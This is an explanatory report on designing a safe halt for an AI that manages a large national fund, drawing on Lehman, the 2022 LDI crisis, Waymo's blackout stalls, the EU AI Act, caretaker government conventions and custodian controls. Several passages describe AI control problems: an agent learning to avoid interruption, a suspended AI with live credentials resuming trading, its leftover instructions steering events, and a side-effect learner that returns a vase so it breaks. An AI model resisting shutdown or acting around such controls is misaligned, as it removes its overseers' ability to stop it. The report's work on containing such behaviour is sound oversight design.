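Ending the trades was much quicker than agreeing what they were worth. Markets were so unsettled that the cost of replacing a trade could be far from its ordinary market value, and each partner made its own calculation. The Japanese bank Nomura appeared to owe Lehman $484 million but later claimed that Lehman owed it $217 million. Lehman attributed the difference to a change in Nomura's valuation method. Lehman and its partners had reached final settlement on only 6% of the contracts by July 2009 and 46% by September 2010. About 1,000 contracts were still open at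 the start of 2013.

Lehman's sudden bankruptcy cost up to $75 billion by one estimate, including 70% of its $48 billion in derivatives receivables. Fleming and Sarkar also report the opposing view that Lehman ultimately lost little on its derivatives because the court overturned some inflated claims.

The example fund would be in a better position than Lehman because it could pay every claim and would have fewer and simpler contracts to value. But if its banks ended the whole currency hedge, they would have to replace it at once. They had agreed to buy 200 billion of foreign currency from the fund and had presumably arranged to sell it on to others, so they would have to buy the same amount elsewhere. That amount equals a fifth of the country's annual output, and buying it would push the home currency down and make imports more expensive. If some banks ended their contracts before others,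 the weaker currency would also increase the margin that the fund owed the rest.

### The short legal stays for failing banks

After Lehman failed, governments passed laws that briefly prevent trading partners from ending their contracts with a failing bank. In the US, the government can appoint the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to take over a failing financial company. Under the statute published by GovInfo, trading partners then cannot use the takeover as grounds to end their contracts until 5 p.m. on the next business day. The corporation can use that time to transfer the contracts to a healthy institution or a temporary company it sets up. It must transfer all of a partner's contracts or none, so it cannot keep the profitable ones and abandon the rest.

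Under *Directive 2014/59/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the EU's stay lasts until midnight at the end of the next business day and applies only if payments and deliveries of collateral continue. Authorities can also suspend payments for a limited time, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Consultation on Requirements for Contractual Provisions for Recognition of Stay Powers* (2020). None of these powers lasts more than two business days, according to *Extending the moratorium tool*, a paper from AFME, a European financial industry group.

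Clearing houses are an exception. They stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee that both sides get what they are due. In the US, a clearing house can close a failing company's positions immediately if the company's new managers do not pay its margin. The EU's stay does not bind clearing houses.

Laws like these would probably not protect the example fund. The American definition of a financial company, which FindLaw reproduces, excludes "a governmental entity" and covers only companies organised under US law. The company must also be in default or in danger of it, whereas the example fund would be solvent on the day of the halt. The EU directive is for banks and investment firms. Even if a stay applied, it would give a new manager only a day or two to take over the contracts.

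The example fund's country could pass a law with a longer stay, but foreign courts might ignore it. HKMA's *Stays on Termination Rights* describes this problem for Hong Kong, where a stay can last up to two business days. It is uncertain whether a foreign court would enforce that stay on a contract governed by another country's law. Banks have dealt with this by agreeing in their contracts to respect such stays. The fund could ask its banks for a similar clause covering a change of manager, and for a longer grace period, but it would have to ask before it needed them.

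### How quickly margin calls grew in September 2022

Over four trading days in September 2022, British pension funds came close to being forced to sell government bonds. Many had put money into liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy long-term government bonds. The value of these bonds rises and falls with the estimated cost of future pensions, so they protect a pension fund against changes in interest rates. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament in a letter that British LDI strategies held more than £1 trillion.

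Suppose an LDI fund owns bonds worth 100 and has borrowed 50 to buy them, leaving a cushion of 50. If bond prices fall by 30%, the bonds are worth 70 and the cushion shrinks to 20. To restore the original ratio of debt to assets, the fund must either sell bonds worth 30 or raise 15 from its investors.

On Friday 23 September the government announced a package of economic measures, and the interest rate on long-term government bonds rose by 0.3 percentage points. On Monday the 30-year rate rose by another 0.5 points. It fell by 0.2 points on Tuesday morning, then rose by 0.67 points by the evening. LDI managers told the Bank of England that some funds would probably have to start winding up the next day.

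Andrew Hauser, the Bank's head of markets, said the calls went from "we are ringing you to let you know" to shouting in two days, according to Investment International's *Mini Budget induced LDI crisis was full scale liquidation event*. The managers had warned on Monday that they might need to sell at least £50 billion of long-term bonds in a short time. The whole market had recently traded an average of £12 billion of those bonds a day, so the sales would have equalled more than four days' trading. Some funds had already tried to sell and failed.

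On Wednesday the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of bonds a day, and the 30-year rate fell by more than a percentage point that same day. It had to buy only £3.7 billion in its first six operations, partly because investors knew it could buy more.

Many of the pension funds were not in trouble overall, because a rise in interest rates often reduces the estimated cost of future pensions by more than it reduces the value of a pension fund's investments. But the lenders wanted cash within days, and LDI funds that pooled money from many small pension funds could not collect it from them in time. The example fund's currency hedge could cause a similar shortage, because losses on the hedge are due in cash, while the matching gains on the hedged assets don't arrive as cash.

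The pound also fell about 4% against the dollar on that Friday. If the home currency fell 4%, the example fund would have to pay 8 billion in margin in one day, more than it pays to citizens in two months.

The pension funds still had people who could answer the phone and sell what they could, but a fund under a total stop might have nobody with the authority to take its banks' calls or sell assets. In December 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, published guidance on preparing for margin calls. BIS's *Liquidity preparedness for margin and collateral calls* says the guidance is for insurers, pension funds, hedge funds, investment funds, family offices and commodity traders, and does not list state funds.

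### A timetable for the example fund

Suppose an operator imposes a total stop on the example fund just before markets open, and nobody else has permission to act. The fund is due to settle 1 billion of agreed purchases that day, its contracts require daily margin, and the home currency falls by 1%. The collateral agreement has the same grace period as the master contract. Days are business days, and amounts are in billions of the home currency.

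| When | What falls due | Amount | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Purchases agreed before the stop | 1 | The sellers do not get their money |
| Day 1 | Margin on the currency hedge | 2 | The banks send notices of a missed payment |
| End of day 2 | Last chance to pay the margin | 2 | The fund is in default |
| Day 3 | The banks may end the hedge | Covers 200 of assets | The fund owes its losses at once and has no hedge |
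| Within the month | Payment to citizens | 3.75 | Households go without it |
| Within the month | Maturing company loans | 12.5 | Companies must repay loans they expected to renew |
| Next annual meetings | Votes on directors | 60% of the votes in each company | Smaller shareholders may gain control |
| Over the following months | Investment decisions | Depends on the projects | Companies postpone projects that need the fund's capital |

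The fund itself must pay out 6.75 billion in the first month, less than 0.4% of its assets. It should receive about 3.75 billion in dividends that month and, if companies repay their maturing loans, another 12.5 billion. It can therefore default in a month when it receives more than twice what it owes.

But the fund needs 3 billion on the first day, before most of the dividends and repayments come in. Selling foreign shares would not raise the money in time, because the cash arrives one or two business days after a sale. Somebody must therefore be able to use cash the fund already holds.

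If the home currency fell by 10% over the month instead of 1%, the margin would be 20 billion and the total 24.75 billion. Even if the fund received every loan repayment and dividend, it would be 8.5 billion short. It could raise this by selling about 4% of its foreign assets, but somebody would need the authority to trade.

### Why the fund is too large to sell or hedge

An operator cannot sell most of the example fund's domestic shares as it would a desk's positions, because there are too few buyers. There are also too few investors to hedge them with. To hedge against a 10% fall in its domestic shares, the fund would need somebody to promise to pay it 150 billion. Domestic banks could not safely promise that much, and the fund owns 60% of them, so it would bear much of their loss. Foreign banks would want to pass the risk on to other investors, but the other shareholders together own only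 1,000 billion of domestic shares, and most of them would lose money in the same fall.

A hedge that size would also make a halt more dangerous. If the fund somehow found banks willing to hedge all 1,500 billion, a 1% rise in domestic share prices would produce a margin call of 15 billion, as much as the fund pays citizens in four months. The fund's shares would also have gained 15 billion, but it could not use them to pay the banks in cash by the next day. The operator's best choice is usually to leave the domestic shares unhedged and accept that their value will change during the halt.

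### How much longer an owner with little debt can wait

Norway's oil fund has about 70% of its money in shares and must be ready for a significant fall in value, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*. Such a fall forces an owner to sell only if it allows somebody to demand cash. The fund can keep its shares because it has not borrowed to buy them.

A second fund with the same 1,850 billion of assets, half of them bought with borrowed money, would owe 925 billion. If it had borrowed through one-month loans maturing evenly over 20 business days, about 46 billion would fall due on each day of the halt, about 15 times what the example fund needs on the first day. If its assets then lost 30% of their value, they would be worth 1,295 billion, leaving the fund with 370 billion after its debts. Many of its lenders would refuse to renew their loans long before that. The example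 fund's assets would lose the same value, but no lender could force it to sell them.

The fund's currency hedge is the main exception, and its contracts could be less urgent than those in the timetable. Suppose the banks agreed to do without daily margin, and each contract lasted three months, with a third maturing each month. A 10% fall in the home currency would then cost about 6.7 billion a month instead of 20 billion immediately. The operator would usually have days or weeks to arrange each payment. If nobody renewed the contracts, the hedge would disappear over three months without any default, as long as the fund paid what it owed. The foreign assets would then be exposed to exchange rates, a risk that an owner without debts can bear for some time.

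The example fund might therefore be able to leave its investments alone for months, but it could not suspend its payments to citizens or its loans to companies for that long.

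## What would a safe halted state be for such a manager?

A safe halted state is one the fund can stay in for a known time without serious harm while its manager is suspended. Engineers usually put a machine in a safe state by cutting its power. That works for a saw but not for a furnace or a car in traffic, and a national fund is more like the furnace or the car.

### How engineers stop machines

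Functional safety engineering deals with control systems on which people's safety depends. One of its standards, IEC 61511, covers plants such as refineries and defines a safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", according to Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state ?*.

The definition is only as clear as the word "safety", which a related standard, IEC 61508, defines as "freedom from unacceptable risk". Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that the standard does not specify who has to accept the risk. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads at the time, and people kept driving, so by this definition the roads were safe. The standard also counts only injury and damage to health as harm, so a fund could miss every payment for a month and still be "safe" if nobody was hurt or fell ill as a result. Anyone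 applying the idea to a fund therefore has to list the harms that matter.

For most industrial machines, the safe state is with the power off, according to the safety equipment maker Pilz. But some processes are safe only while they keep running, and others must go through several steps to reach a safe state, according to Instrumentation Tools. The blast furnaces at Scunthorpe are of the first kind, because they can set solid if nobody feeds them. Electropedia's *safe fall-back state* (2017) defines that term as a safe state in which a system does less than usual. This is closer to what a fund needs, because some of its work has to continue.

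Another standard, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways to stop a machine. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and Schneider Electric both describe them, and the last column of the table applies them to an AI manager.

| Stop category | Machine | AI manager |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | Loses all access immediately |
| 1 | Comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | Finishes its open tasks, then loses access |
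| 2 | Comes to a controlled stop and keeps power | Keeps its access, with an instruction to do nothing |

Category 2 is for changes of operating mode, not emergencies, according to the sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category*. An AI that still has its passwords can start trading again, just as a machine that still has power can start moving again, so an operator who distrusts the AI should not rely on telling it to stop.

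A category 1 stop suits many machines because it keeps the power on until the motor has braked them. For a fund, it would mean letting the AI settle its trades and renew the month's loans before it lost access. If the operator is halting the AI because its decisions look wrong, these last decisions are suspect too. A category 0 stop, which cuts access at once, avoids that risk but leaves the trades unsettled and the loans unrenewed. The operator can avoid both problems only if someone other than the AI can finish this work.

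### Driverless cars that stopped in the road

A driverless car that cannot complete a trip is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, not just cut its power at 50 kilometres an hour. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines that condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. Which stops qualify depends on where the car operates. A car on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights on clearly qualifies, but Stanford CIS (2022) asked whether a car standing in a lane of moving traffic could too.

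Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco, faced this question on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood in the road while they waited.

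City officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The Voice of San Francisco noted that the number of cars was lower because some stopped more than once. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

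Each car stopped as a precaution. A pause of a few seconds at one dark junction harms nobody, but hundreds of longer pauses on the same evening blocked the city's streets, and some of the stalled cars blocked each other. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car separately. Smith, a law professor, has argued for years that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, because a car that pauses in an active lane may not deserve the label. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025), which an industry group published shortly before the blackout, classifies the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped.

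The cars also needed the most help when it was scarcest. Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company. A state law now requires companies operating driverless cars to let emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds.

Halting the fund could create a similar queue. Suppose its average loan to a company is 5 million. The 12.5 billion that matures each month is then 2,500 loans, or 125 every business day. If the AI had been approving these and each now took one person two days to review, the fund would need 250 reviewers. With 50, it would fall behind by 100 loans a day, and each borrower in the queue would have to find the money to repay.

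Waymo eventually suspended its service and had the cars pull over, park, and return to their depots in waves. The company said this kept them from adding to the congestion. Of its two ways of stopping a car, the safer one involved more movement.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law uses the engineers' phrase "safe state". The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". The article does not define the phrase, but its stated purpose is to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it may not cover a purely financial loss, though it might cover the loss of a household's income.

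The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The duty was delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so developers still have no official standard for a safe stop.

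The Act would probably not cover an AI just because it manages a fund. Annex III does not mention managing investments, voting shares or lending to companies. It does include assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding on behalf of a public authority whether people are eligible for essential public assistance (artificialintelligenceact.eu). An AI that decided which households qualified for a hardship payment would therefore be high-risk. An equal payment to every citizen is a harder case, because it may not be "assistance" and there is little eligibility to assess. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives unemployment benefits, income support and social housing as examples, but excludes systems that assess companies' claims for reimbursement.

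The law firm William Fry, describing draft guidelines from the Commission, says that a whole system is high-risk if any one of its functions is. On that reading, an AI that screened applicants for hardship payments would need a safe stop for its trading and voting as well. A fund could avoid this by giving the screening to a separate program.

A general-purpose AI also counts as high-risk under the Act if its developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding.

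The EU's separate rules on kill functionality already cover trading. But EU law would probably leave the fund's owner to decide what a safe halt is for votes, loans to companies and universal payments.

### Why doing nothing is hard to define

Two papers by AI researchers explain why it is not enough to define the safe state as the one in which the AI does nothing.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies whether an AI that learns from rewards would come to avoid being stopped. In its example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and brings it in. The robot loses reward whenever this happens, so it may learn to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

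The paper's solution is to keep interruptions from affecting what the robot learns about its task. When somebody presses the button, a second set of rules, the interruption policy, overrides the robot's own policy and chooses its actions. In the model, this happens with probability θ. This probability starts below 1, so that the robot sometimes carries on and learns what would have happened, and it can rise towards 1 over time. The paper proves that Q-learning, a common learning method, eventually behaves as if there would be no interruptions. Sarsa, another method, needs a small change to do the same.

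The result concerns whether an AI learns to avoid the button. People still have to write the interruption policy, which sets out what should happen after somebody presses it. "Go indoors" is an adequate policy for the robot, but the fund's owner would need one that covered loans, votes and margin calls. Orseau and Armstrong also left open the case of a scheduled interruption, in which the AI should prepare its work so that the stop does little damage. For a fund, advance notice would be useful for maintenance but dangerous if the operator suspected the AI of misconduct.

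Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to discourage an AI from causing damage that its instructions did not mention. They subtracted a penalty from its reward according to how far it had moved the world from a baseline, meaning the state the world would otherwise be in. Their measure of the damage is:

average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

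R measures how easily the AI can reach state s from the baseline or from the current situation. An action that closes off many possible futures, such as breaking a vase, gets a large penalty, while one the AI can easily undo gets a small one.

The hard part is choosing the baseline. One option is the state of the world at the start, but that gives the AI a reason to prevent ordinary changes. In one of the paper's simulations, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it. A second option is the state the world would be in if the AI had never acted. In another simulation, the AI earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have without the AI.

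The paper favors a third baseline, which compares each of the AI's actions with doing nothing at that moment. This removes the reason to put the vase back. But it works well only if doing nothing is harmless. A driver who does nothing on a bend, for example, goes off the road.

All three baselines cause trouble for the example fund:

- **The state at the start** would mean keeping every holding as it was on the day of the halt, even if a company wanted to repay its loan early.
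- **A world in which the AI had never acted** is impossible to reconstruct after it has managed most of the economy for years.
- **Doing nothing from now on** would let 12.5 billion in loans lapse every month.

The last problem comes from the loan contracts, which end unless somebody renews them. If they continued unless somebody cancelled them, an inactive fund would go on financing its companies. The owner can therefore make a halt safer by changing in advance what happens when nobody acts.

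### Five tests for a halted state

The owner has to judge a halted state by its results, because doing nothing is not reliably safe. Five tests cover most of the harms described so far.

1. **Debts are paid.** The fund makes every payment it owes on time, including margin and the monthly payments to citizens. A fund with plenty of assets can fail this test within two business days, as the timetable of its debts shows.
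2. **Control of companies does not pass to others.** No smaller shareholder gains power over a company because the fund's votes are missing.
3. **The state can be reversed.** When the halt ends, the owner can put things back roughly as they were. A company that went bankrupt because nobody renewed its loan would fail this test, and so would the sale of a controlling stake.
4. **The suspect manager has no discretion.** The AI makes no choices during the halt, and none of its earlier choices take effect unless somebody has checked them.
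5. **The maximum duration is known.** The owner can name the date by which the state will fail one of the other tests if nobody intervenes.

An AI can fail the fourth test even after it loses access, because scheduled trades, payment lists or voting instructions it left behind can still influence events. The operator should therefore take the list of citizens from a government register, for example, rather than from the AI's files. People may still need the AI's records to find out which loans mature next. They can read a date from a loan contract without giving the AI any power, but they do give it power if they follow its recommendation on whether to renew the loan.

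In the fifth test, the earliest deadline determines how long the fund can stay halted. If the fund can pay its debts for 60 days, protect its control of companies for 200 days and keep its borrowers solvent for 30 days, it can stay halted for 30 days.

### Five candidates

In a total freeze, nobody may use the fund's assets. With fixed holdings and automatic payments, the fund buys and sells nothing, and a simple program pays what the fund owes. The program also renews maturing loans on their old terms, since the holdings would otherwise shrink by 12.5 billion a month. In caretaker mode, somebody carries out routine duties and honours existing commitments but makes no major new ones. In a handover, a standby manager takes over all four authorities. In a gradual sale, the fund sells its companies until little is left to manage.

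| Candidate | Debts paid? | Control kept? | Reversible? | AI has no discretion? | Duration known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total freeze | No | Only until the next annual meetings | Less so each week | Yes | Yes, two business days at most |
| Fixed holdings with automatic payments | Yes, while the cash lasts | Yes, with standing voting instructions | Mostly | Yes, if the AI did not write the rules | No, it depends on the exchange rate |
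| Caretaker mode | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Only if somebody else does the work | Only if the owner sets a limit |
| Handover to a standby manager | Yes, if it is ready on the first day | Yes, though the standby manager casts the votes | Depends on its decisions | Yes, unless it relies on the AI's advice | Only if the owner sets a limit |
| Gradual sale | Yes, if somebody handles them meanwhile | No | No | Yes, if somebody else chooses the buyers | No, it depends on finding buyers |

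The total freeze does well on the fourth test and badly on most of the others. It could still be useful for a few hours while the operator finds out what went wrong, much as a driverless car can safely pause for a few seconds at a dark junction.

Fixed holdings with automatic payments would last much longer, but nobody could be sure how long. Suppose the fund keeps 10 billion of its foreign assets in cash and spends 1 billion on purchases agreed before the halt. The other 9 billion covers the margin on a 4.5% fall in the home currency. In a calm year that might be enough for months, but a one-day fall of 4%, like the pound's in September 2022, would leave the fund with only 1 billion. The owner could let the custodian sell foreign bonds whenever the cash fell below a set level, but the holdings would then no longer be entirely fixed.

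The program would also renew loans to companies that were bound to fail. If these loans made up 2% of the total, they would come to 0.25 billion a month, or 1.5 billion over six months. That is a modest cost compared with the 73.5 billion in loans to sound companies that the program would renew over the same period. The cost would rise if borrowers discovered that the program never refused anyone, so it should not increase any loan.

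A gradual sale is the closest equivalent to winding down a bank's trading business, and it is the least suitable of the five for a temporary halt. If the example fund found buyers for 5 billion of its domestic shares every month, it would need 50 months to reduce its stake from 60% to 50%, and 25 years to sell the whole stake. Meanwhile, somebody would still have to vote the remaining shares, renew the loans and pay the citizens. Selling may be the right policy for an owner that no longer wants such a fund, but the fund would still need a halted state during the sale.

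That leaves caretaker mode, which limits what anyone may do, and the handover, which changes who does it. A standby manager with full powers could sell companies or replace their boards, and the owner might be unable to undo its decisions. The officials who took over Nexperia's votes are now looking for new investors, against its owner's wishes. But an AI left in charge under caretaker rules could still choose which loans counted as routine. The strongest arrangement combines the two by giving a standby manager only caretaker powers. Somebody has to prepare that manager before the halt.

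### What a caretaker may do

Many parliamentary democracies restrict their governments in this way around elections. Ministers are still legally in office but may soon lose their mandate, so by convention they avoid decisions that would bind their successors.

In Australia, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet sets out the rules for caretaker governments in its *Guidance on Caretaker Conventions*. The rules apply from the dissolution of the House of Representatives until the election result is clear or a new government takes office. Departments continue ordinary administration, such as paying pensions and salaries, but the government avoids major policy decisions, significant appointments and major contracts. It can make a temporary appointment if a post cannot stay empty. For a contract that cannot wait, the government can consult the opposition or include a clause that lets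 the next government cancel.

New Zealand's *Cabinet Manual* gives an order of preference for handling significant decisions when it is unclear who will govern next. Ministers should first try to postpone the decision. If they cannot, they should make a temporary arrangement, such as briefly extending a contract. If that is also impossible, they should decide only after consulting other parties to establish that a majority in parliament supports the action.

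These rules transfer fairly well to the example fund. A caretaker would pay the citizens, meet margin calls, renew loans for short periods and vote to keep the current directors. It would not buy companies, approve mergers or sign long contracts. If it had to make a larger decision, it would consult someone outside the fund, such as a parliamentary committee, as ministers consult the opposition.

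The word "major" is vague, and the Australian guidance does not define it by an amount. It lists what ministers should consider, which is a decision's importance, the resources it commits and whether the parties disagree about it. It also describes the conventions as a matter of judgement, not law. The fund would face many borderline cases. A company might need to increase its loan from 40 million to 55 million to avoid bankruptcy. A bank might issue new shares, and the fund would have to buy 60% of them to keep its stake. Buying them would be a large new investment, but refusing would reduce the fund's stake, possibly permanently.

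A caretaker under pressure can also expand its powers. Belgium went 541 days without a new government after its June 2010 election. In October 2011, its caretaker government bought the Belgian arm of Dexia, a failing bank, for €4 billion. The purchase was hardly routine, but waiting might have been worse. A caretaker for the fund would face similar emergencies if the halt lasted long enough, and each exception would make the next one easier to justify.

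Clearer limits would help. The owner could set a maximum size for any new commitment, forbid any that lasted more than three months, and require outside approval for the rest. But short renewals would pile up. In the first three months of a halt, the caretaker would renew 12.5 billion of loans a month. In the fourth month, the loans renewed in the first would mature again, along with another 12.5 billion of the original ones, making 25 billion. The monthly total would reach 37.5 billion in the seventh month and 50 billion in the tenth, four times the starting amount. After a year, every loan would be on a three-month term, and few companies would risk ordering a machine that took five years to pay for itself.

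Caretaker governments rarely face this problem because an election normally ends their work within weeks or months. A halted fund has no such deadline, so its owner has to set one. Three months would be a reasonable first limit for the example fund, since the caretaker would not have to renew any loan twice in that time.

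## Can trading, voting, lending and payouts be stopped separately?

If the AI's trades look wrong but its loans look sound, the operator may want to suspend only its trading authority. Existing funds suggest this is possible. Japan's state pension fund stopped lending shares for more than four years while continuing its other work, and the managers of Norway's oil fund have no power over withdrawals. But trading, voting, lending and payouts draw on the same cash and affect the same companies, so stopping one can disable another or leave the AI with a different way to do what the operator wanted to prevent.

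### Five possible stops

Loans to companies and share lending both fall under lending authority but have little else in common, so the table lists them separately. It shows all five stops applied to the example fund.

| Authority | Who could hold it | What a stop blocks | What happens if nobody acts | Who takes over | How long the stop can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | The AI or outside asset managers | Purchases, sales and hedges | Holdings stay as they are and hedges expire | Standby traders, for hedges and cash only | Months for new investments, days for hedges |
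| Voting | The AI or independent officials | Votes at shareholder meetings | Directors stay until a meeting replaces them | Officials with standing instructions | Until the next important meeting |
| Loans to companies | The AI or a state lending bank | New and renewed loans | 12.5 billion a month falls due | Loan officers who renew on the old terms | Days |
| Share lending | The AI or a lending agent | New loans of shares | Borrowers keep the shares they have | A lending agent, for recalls and collateral | Years |
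| Payouts | The AI or the finance ministry | Payments to citizens | Households go without | A government payments office | Until the next payment date |

An operator who stops trading has to let some trades through, because the fund may need to renew a currency hedge this week or sell bonds tomorrow to meet a margin call. The operator has even less time with loans, because about 0.6 billion of them matures each business day, assuming 20 business days in a month.

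### How somebody outside the AI enforces a stop

A stop that the AI has to carry out itself works only if the AI complies. The custodian is in the best position to enforce a stop, because it holds the shares and most of the cash.

The owner gives the AI separate credentials for trading, voting, lending and payouts. A credential is a password or cryptographic key that proves who sent an instruction. The operator can then cancel the lending credential and leave the others working. If a single credential covers all four, the operator can't stop one without stopping the rest.

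When an instruction arrives, the custodian checks that the credential is still valid and covers that kind of instruction. For payments, the custodian also checks that the recipient is on a list of permitted payees and that the amount is within set limits.

Suppose the example country has 15 million citizens, each of whom receives 250 a month. The custodian pays only accounts on a government register, at most 250 a month to each person and at most 0.75 billion a day in total, so the monthly total of 3.75 billion goes out over five days. If the AI tried to send 40 million to a construction company, the custodian would refuse because the company is not on the register. If somebody had corrupted the account numbers in the register, the daily limit would still keep the loss to at most 0.75 billion, provided an operator noticed the problem on the first evening.

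These checks catch payments that should not be made, but they don't detect missing ones. If the AI left out a million people, every payment it did send would still pass, so the custodian would also have to count the payments and compare the total with the register.

The AI must not be able to change the list or the limits. The owner could require two people to approve each new payee and a two-day wait before the first payment. The limits must also block payments automatically, whereas Knight Capital's $2 million limit had no automatic block.

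For loans, the list would contain the fund's existing borrowers, and each borrower's limit would be its present debt. A custodian can check whether a company owes 25 million, so it can hold the AI to routine renewals. Somebody else has to judge new loans, because the custodian can't tell whether the company deserves another 25 million.

Some of the AI's actions don't go through the custodian. The AI agrees currency contracts directly with banks, and the custodian sees only the resulting payments. The operator has to tell those banks at once that the AI is no longer allowed to trade, because in many legal systems a bank that wasn't warned could hold the fund to a contract the AI made after its suspension. The operator should also cancel any votes the AI has submitted in advance. Even so, company directors may keep following the AI's advice, much as Nexperia's managers in China ignored the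 people who legally controlled the company.

The example fund owns 60% of every bank in the country, so the choice of custodian is also a problem. If a domestic bank held the assets, the AI could help choose the directors of the bank that is supposed to refuse its instructions. The central bank would be a safer custodian for the domestic shares. A foreign custodian would be independent too, but it would have to obey its own government, as Libya's custodians did.

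### The US savings plan whose board may not vote

No one needs to stop a manager from using a power it never had. The Thrift Savings Plan, a retirement plan for US federal employees, owns shares through funds that copy market indexes. Under the U.S. Code, the plan's board, its executive director, all other government agencies and the employees whose savings are invested "may not exercise voting rights" attached to those shares.

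Outside investment firms manage the share funds, and the law does not stop them from voting. So this permanently stops one holder from voting, while another still can.

A second rule separates investment policy from trading. The board can direct the executive director to carry out its policies, but with one exception it may not order an investment in a specific asset, according to the statute published by GovInfo. The board can remove the director for good cause if four members agree, so it can replace the person in charge of investing without taking over the investing.

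The example fund could copy this by never giving the AI control of the fund's votes. An operator who suspended the AI would then have no votes to reassign, and no company would notice a change. But the fund would have to divide the votes among several investment firms, for the same reason it would need several administrators.

### Japan's stop on share lending

Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF) already divides its work. External managers choose its shares, talk to the companies and vote. GPIF does not buy shares itself, according to its *Stewardship Activities Report 2025-2026* (2026).

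GPIF began lending foreign shares in 2014 and stopped in December 2019. GPIF's *Suspension of Stock Lending Activities* (2019) gives two reasons. First, ownership passes to the borrower for the length of the loan, which leaves a gap in GPIF's holding. GPIF required its managers to vote all the shares they held, and they could not vote shares on loan. Second, GPIF could not find out who the final borrower was or what the borrower wanted the shares for. GPIF continued to lend bonds, which carry no votes at shareholder meetings.

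Suspending stock lending cost GPIF some income. *World's largest pension fund halts stock lending to short sellers* (Kelly, 2019) reports that GPIF had earned 37.58 billion yen in lending fees over three years, or about 12.5 billion yen a year. At that rate, it would have earned more than 50 billion yen between the suspension and its decision in March 2024 to resume lending.

Nobody else seems to have lost much. When GPIF announced the decision, it said a study it carried out in fiscal 2022 had found no effect on share prices or on the market for borrowing shares. Stopping share lending for four years was harmless because traders could borrow from other owners. The case doesn't show what would happen if loans to companies were stopped, because those companies may have nobody else to borrow from.

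GPIF said in 2019 that it might reconsider its halt on share lending if the lending became more transparent, but it set no date or precise test. By 2024 it still could not always identify the final borrower. It resumed lending anyway, because regulators in the US and Europe had begun to require reports on these loans and because other pension funds had found ways to lend shares and still vote.

The new rules are stricter. GPIF's lending agent must be able to recall shares, and must take steps against "empty voting", in which someone borrows shares only to vote them. GPIF limits the proportion of shares it lends and monitors the loans, collateral and votes. It has no plans to lend Japanese shares. GPIF's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2024* confirms that lending of foreign shares restarted that year.

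### Norway's split over withdrawals

The managers of Norway's national fund do not control its payouts. Under the Norwegian government's *Government Pension Fund Act* (2020), the fund's capital can go only to the state budget, and only after a resolution of the Storting, Norway's parliament. The finance ministry sets the investment strategy, while Norges Bank, the central bank, invests the money and votes the shares independently of the ministry. Under a 2001 rule, withdrawals should follow the fund's expected real return over time, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*. That return is currently estimated at 3% a year.

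If Norway suspended its investment managers, parliament could still decide how much to withdraw from the fund. The state would also need the cash, since the fund pays for about 27% of the 2026 state budget, according to the Norwegian government. In some years, incoming oil and gas money can cover the withdrawal without anyone selling the fund's shares. In 2025, for example, the state put 327 billion kroner more into the fund than it took out, because its oil and gas income was much larger than the deficit that the fund covers.

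Even then, the system depends on some trading. The state receives part of its oil income in kroner and part in foreign currency, and Norges Bank exchanges one for the other on the finance ministry's behalf. The bank planned to buy foreign currency worth 150 million kroner a day in November 2024, according to its *Foreign exchange transactions in November 2024* (2024). Stopping all trading would have interrupted these purchases too.

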